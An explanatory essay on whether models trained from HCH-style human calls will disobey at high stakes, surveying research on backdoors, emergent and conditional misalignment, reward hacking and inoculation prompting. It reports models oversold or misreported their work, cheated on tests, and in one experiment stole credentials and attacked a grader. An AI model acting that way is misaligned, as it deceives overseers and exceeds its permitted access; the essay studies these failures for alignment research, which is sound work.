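A model trained on calls from HCH may meet stronger reasons to disobey in use than any it saw in training. The doctoral student who reviewed iterated amplification expected that if people keep to a rulebook during training, the model will infer that it should do so elsewhere too. The commenter with the "42" example disagreed, arguing that if the training data contain no case with equally strong reasons to break the rules, some models will keep to them regardless and others won't. The student accepted that a model would struggle to infer the right behaviour from such data, and had also come to think that iterated amplification assumes some other way to check what a model has learned, such as very powerful tools for inspecting its internal workings.

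### Rules that fit the same record

Suppose a project records 10,000 calls, all on low-stakes questions such as the price of one tram line. People follow instructions on 9,990 of them and lapse on the other ten, and nothing about the questions explains which ten. A model trained on this record could learn to fail at random on one question in 1,000, whatever the stakes. It could also learn to treat the lapses as noise and always comply, or to comply unless the stakes are high and then do whatever it judges best.

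The ten lapses don't help rule out disobedience at high stakes. A model could lapse at random on ordinary questions and also disobey whenever the stakes are high. It would be exactly as likely to produce this record as a model that only lapses at random, so anyone who thought the two equally likely before seeing the record should still think so afterwards. A perfect record wouldn't help either, because a model that always complies and a model that complies unless the stakes are high would both produce it.

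Rare, harmless lapses, or their absence, are poor evidence of how a worker will behave when the stakes are high. Someone who skips a step on a question about trams because they are tired may take more care over evacuating a city. In an emergency, even a worker who has never skipped a step may disregard the manual if they expect disobeying it to do enough good to outweigh their reluctance to break a rule.

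Stakes are also a matter of degree. If the largest decision in the record involves $1 million, the record is consistent with rules of disobeying above $10 million, disobeying above $1 billion, and never disobeying. A test with a $100 million decision could rule out the $10 million threshold, but not the $1 billion one.

The rule a model learns must then depend on something other than the record, such as its earlier training on human writing, which often shows decent people breaking rules to save lives. A model that imitates people accurately may therefore disobey when the stakes are high.

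### What tests can rule out

Suppose one question in 10,000 is high-stakes. The table compares the three rules over a million questions, 100 of them high-stakes. The last column gives the chance that a model answers 10,000 randomly chosen test questions without a failure.

| Rule | Failures in a million questions | Failures on the 100 high-stakes questions | Chance of a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
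| Fail at random on 0.1% of questions | 1,000 | 0.1 on average | Less than 0.01% |
| Always comply | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Comply unless the stakes are high | 100 | 100 | 37% |

The model that disobeys on every high-stakes question fails a tenth as often overall as the model with random lapses. A project that chose the model with the lower average failure rate would therefore pick the one that is 1,000 times as likely to fail on a high-stakes question.

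Designers learn far more from testing high-stakes questions directly. If a model fails on a share p of such questions, the chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. That chance is below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, designers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 tests and 0.1% after 3,000.

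Collecting 3,000 high-stakes questions from ordinary use would take about 30 million questions. Even then, if the model answered a million questions a day and failed on 0.1% of the high-stakes ones, it would have a serious failure about every ten days.

The bound also holds only for questions like those in the test. Designers can't put a real city at risk, so they have to invent the emergency. A model that disobeys only when it believes the danger is real might recognise that the emergency is invented and comply every time. More such tests would make 3/n smaller but provide no evidence about real emergencies. Tests of people have a similar limit. A project could find out whether debate judges break a rule for a $10,000 donation to charity, but not whether they would break it to prevent a catastrophe.

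### When there is time to correct mistakes

Developers can narrow the gap between training and use by continuing to train the model on the questions it actually receives. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes when this is enough. He calls stakes low when no small number of decisions matters much, and only average behaviour matters over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. Among other things, this requires that AI systems be unable to seize resources quickly or corrupt their own training.

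Under these conditions, developers don't have to anticipate difficult questions. When a new kind of question arrives, the model may answer badly for a while, but developers retrain it on the new cases before the errors add up to much. Christiano gives a formal version of the goal. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions before developers can retrain on the results, and T the total number of decisions. Compared with an aligned model, the total loss should grow no faster than

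ρk√T.

Suppose a bad decision costs at most $10 (ρ) and retraining takes 100 decisions (k). Ignoring constant factors, the loss over a million decisions is at most $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is at most $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. But if a bad decision could cost $1 billion, the possible damage before any retraining, ρk, is $100 billion, and the guarantee is of little use.

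Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for learning problems with a convex loss, which roughly means that the learner can't get stuck in a solution that is better than similar solutions but not the best overall. Neural networks don't satisfy that condition. Christiano thought it was reasonable to expect a similar bound for them, and said the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with it.

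He treats low-stakes decisions as an easier part of the alignment problem to solve first and leaves catastrophes for separate work. Low-stakes decisions can still lead to disaster if AI systems make things worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

The argument also assumes that the model learns from a good objective. In HCH, people supply that objective, so retraining should remove random lapses but will reward any override that most raters would make themselves. And if a model complies except when the stakes are high, developers have nothing to correct until the first high-stakes question, when even one error may be unacceptable.

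Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) gives reason to doubt one reader's claim, in a comment on Christiano's post, that existing techniques were good enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved. It describes models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that oversold their work, skipped the harder parts of long tasks while claiming to have finished, and sometimes cheated without making this clear. They did so mostly on difficult tasks and on work that software can't easily check.

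Redwood Research blames this mainly on poor training incentives, created by how developers grade work that is hard to check. Redwood based its account largely on one person's unusually demanding use of these models, and predicted that the problems would probably shrink a great deal within a year. But each of these failures was minor, so developers had the chance to correct them. If graders reward work that only looks complete, further training with the same graders won't fix the problem.

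### Training for the worst case

When even one error would be unacceptable, developers have to find it before the model makes it in real use. In adversarial training, people or other models search for inputs that make the model fail, and developers then train it to behave correctly on those inputs. Testers can write 3,000 emergencies instead of waiting for that many to come up in 30 million ordinary questions, and they can focus on the kinds that seem most likely to make the model disobey.

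Adversarial training requires a definition of failure. Suppose a tester tells the model that its answer will help someone poison a reservoir, and the model refuses to answer, although the manual requires it to. Alice has to decide whether this is a failure or what she wants. If she leaves the decision to people who would override the manual, their labels may train the model to override it more reliably. Christiano expected finding a good specification for adversarial training to be similar to finding a good objective for low-stakes decisions, which was one of his reasons for starting with low-stakes decisions.

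Training on invented emergencies is also a problem, because it could teach a model to comply in all emergencies or only in those that resemble the invented ones. There is some evidence that hidden conditional behaviour can survive further training. In a 2024 experiment that Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave maliciously whenever a trigger appeared. Under some conditions, the behaviour persisted through further training on examples, training by reward and adversarial training. The experiment shows that such a rule can be hard to remove, but because the researchers planted it on purpose, it doesn't show that ordinary training is likely to create one.

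### From bad code to bad behaviour in general

The concern so far has been a rule that the training record leaves open, but the model might also learn something broader from the lapses themselves. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found an example of this, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing security holes that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention.

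The resulting model wrote insecure code. It also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. According to Dubiński and colleagues, about 20% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the questions were worded to resemble programming tasks.

The same code did not have this effect when users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code didn't cause it either. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request mattered because it gave an innocent reason for the insecure code. If so, what a model learns from an action depends partly on what kind of person would plausibly have taken it.

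In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found more direct evidence for this explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and advice on each subject made the model broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. Inside the model, they found a pattern of activity associated with morally questionable characters, which they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original model made it misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

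These datasets consisted entirely of bad answers, so Wang and colleagues also tested mixtures of good and bad ones. With 6,000 examples in total, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the data. When a model trained on insecure code was then trained on only 120 examples of secure code, it gave almost no misaligned answers on the same test.

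The inspection method was more sensitive than the test questions. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the "toxic persona" pattern was already more active, though the model still gave no misaligned answers on the test. The doctoral student thought iterated amplification would need this sort of tool. But Wang and colleagues knew what behaviour to look for and could easily produce it. Someone inspecting a model for willingness to disobey in emergencies might have no examples of that behaviour to start from.

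### Misbehaviour that appears only on cue

Mixing in good data may also hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, then asked them ordinary test questions with and without a reminder of the bad examples. One experiment used 6,000 recipes in which the fish dishes were poisonous and the others were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

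They repeated the test with insecure code, and the reminder was an instruction to format answers as a Python string. The table includes the original experiment for comparison.

| Training data | Misaligned answers on ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only, GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversation, GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
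| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversation, GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Even 5% insecure code produced some misalignment with the reminder. The last row weakens the earlier finding that a legitimate request prevents the problem, although GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated conversations to bad financial, medical and sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly, so good data does not always hide the problem.

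These results show that ordinary training can produce a model that behaves well except under a particular condition, and that a standard test can miss this completely. If the Python instruction appeared in one question in 10,000, it would cause the model in the table's second row to give about 22 misaligned answers per million questions.

These experiments are less informative about high stakes. The poisonous recipes all involved fish, so the model could learn that link from its data. In the record of 10,000 tram questions, no lapse is connected with high stakes, so a model would have to get that link from elsewhere, for example from its general knowledge of when people break rules. The experiments are closer to a record in which people disobey on one recognisable subject, such as epidemics. They suggest that a model trained on that record might copy the disobedience and also behave badly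 in other ways whenever an epidemic comes up.

### Cheating for a better score

Models can also learn misbehaviour that nobody demonstrates. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by altering the tests meant to check its code. Each cheat may be harmless in itself. Yet according to *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to cheat on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry, then produced fantasies about establishing dictatorships.

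Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect in a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned during training to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. The model gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it was more likely than a version trained under a stricter grader to claim results from tools it could not use and to remove safety checks that interfered with its objective.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking in a realistic version of Anthropic's training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the models that learned to cheat became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on conversations then eliminated the misalignment in conversation-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks by itself.

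In a larger experiment, reported in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew to be open to cheating. They then put it in simulations of recent incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model stole credentials, attacked outside systems to get the answer key and tried to take over the grader. In another simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered a similar attack and stopped for ethical reasons, but it attacked anyway. Before it was trained on the flawed environments, the model had never made an unauthorised attack.

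This is the strongest evidence so far that small failures in training can lead to large ones in use. It also suggests another rule that fits the record of people's calls, which is to do whatever earns a good rating. As long as raters approve of obedient answers, a model following this rule will behave like one that always complies, but it will behave differently once attacking the grader would earn a better rating than honest work. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, the model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader or no misbehaviour that would score well, and they warn that its misalignment is very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests.

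Unlike a lapse by H, the cheating was repeatedly rewarded in training. If Bob skips a step once in 1,000 calls and the raters mark the answer down, training doesn't reinforce skipping. A phrase that reliably makes raters approve a bad answer is much closer to the cheating, because training rewards the model each time it uses the phrase.

### Changing what the bad examples teach

If a model learns from the apparent reason for an action, developers may be able to limit the damage by supplying a different reason. This is the idea behind inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that asks for or permits the bad behaviour, then leave it out when the model is used. In HCH, Alice could add a line to the calls on which Bob ignored the manual, saying he was free to do so. The model could then learn that people ignore the manual when they have permission.

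*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) describes a small test in which training favoured answers that were both playful and brief, as a flawed overseer might when only playfulness was wanted. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts, but after training it showed almost none of the extra brevity. The request had already made its answers brief, so training put little pressure on it to become brief in general.

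MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model that cheating was acceptable reduced misalignment by 75–90% in their experiments, and Anthropic began using the technique to train Claude. But models trained this way still learn the unwanted behaviour. Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well without an instruction, but one such as "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree.

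Dubiński and colleagues found that even an instruction with the opposite meaning could have this effect. In their dataset, 90 of about 3,090 examples gave answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. When a user asked for that format, a model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" did so almost always when the instruction was present and rarely when it was absent. They also did so quite often when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording had this effect. Alice would therefore have to check that a reminder never to ignore the manual didn't make an inoculated model more likely to ignore it.

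The method of training also affects how far small failures spread. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give false answers to trivia questions when instructed to. When they repeated that instruction in later tests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning behind each false answer reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning may have helped by stating the innocent explanation for the false answers. A project could ask people to record why they departed from the manual, but this would help only if they gave their real reasons.

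Some researchers worried that inoculation could teach models to ignore their instructions. If developers tell a model to cheat and then train it on an honest answer, the training rewards the model for disobeying the prompt. Wichers tested this by adding such instructions to data that contained no bad behaviour. Training on programming tasks did not affect how well the model followed other instructions, but training on Reddit data made it follow them less well. Wichers also found that inoculation became less effective with longer training on bad data, perhaps because the model learned to ignore the added instruction.

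Every recorded lapse in HCH raises the same worry, even without inoculation, because the model is trained on a prompt that contains the manual's rule and an answer that breaks it. A few scattered lapses among thousands of obedient answers probably have little effect. But if most answers on a subject break the rule, the model could learn that it need not follow rules on that subject, or perhaps on others.

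Alice could avoid adding contradictions by inoculating only the lapses, but she would have to find them first. Wichers points out that developers can instead use one instruction for all the data, if they know what bad behaviour the data will teach. This worked on programming data in which half of the solutions cheated, but a researcher on another inoculation project had found a general instruction much less effective on a similarly mixed dataset.

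Another participant in that discussion suggested training on 10,000 unchecked examples with a prompt that permits cheating, and on 100 carefully checked ones with an ordinary prompt. The 100 would have to include cases where the model could have cheated and didn't. For HCH, these would be examples of people who followed the manual despite a strong reason not to, and the record of tram questions has no such examples.

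### Sloppy and well-meant disobedience

Most of these experiments used data that researchers had made bad on purpose. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary human error in another part of their study, where they fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed material written by people, including wrong solutions to maths problems and insecure code from real software projects. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but those models had also become incoherent, and training on good human answers had a similar effect. Among models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The "toxic persona" pattern was also not very active.

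This is encouraging for a project whose workers are merely careless. It is not conclusive, because incoherence and misalignment increased together during training, so excluding the incoherent models may also have excluded those that learned most from the data. Wang and colleagues did not rule out that more clearly malicious human data could cause broad misalignment.

A study with artificial errors supports the same conclusion, though less reliably. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that was between 10% and 90% correct. They found that wrong financial, medical and legal answers noticeably affected the model's morals only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and that bad code did not affect them. But elsewhere in the paper they report a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers with only 10–25% bad data, so the paper's thresholds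 deserve little weight.

It is harder to predict whether deliberate overrides in training would lead to larger failures. If a model learns the character of whoever would plausibly have given the answers it is trained on, a skipped step suggests somebody tired or bored, and there is little reason to expect such a person to do something drastic in an emergency. But an H who drops a question about trams to write about preventing a pandemic suggests somebody principled who breaks rules when enough is at stake. A model could learn that character from a few harmless overrides and behave well on almost every question, yet be more willing to disobey as the stakes rise. None of these experiments trained a model on people who broke an instruction for what they believed was a good reason. A project could do so with small, harmless overrides and then test the model on questions where more seems to be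 at stake.
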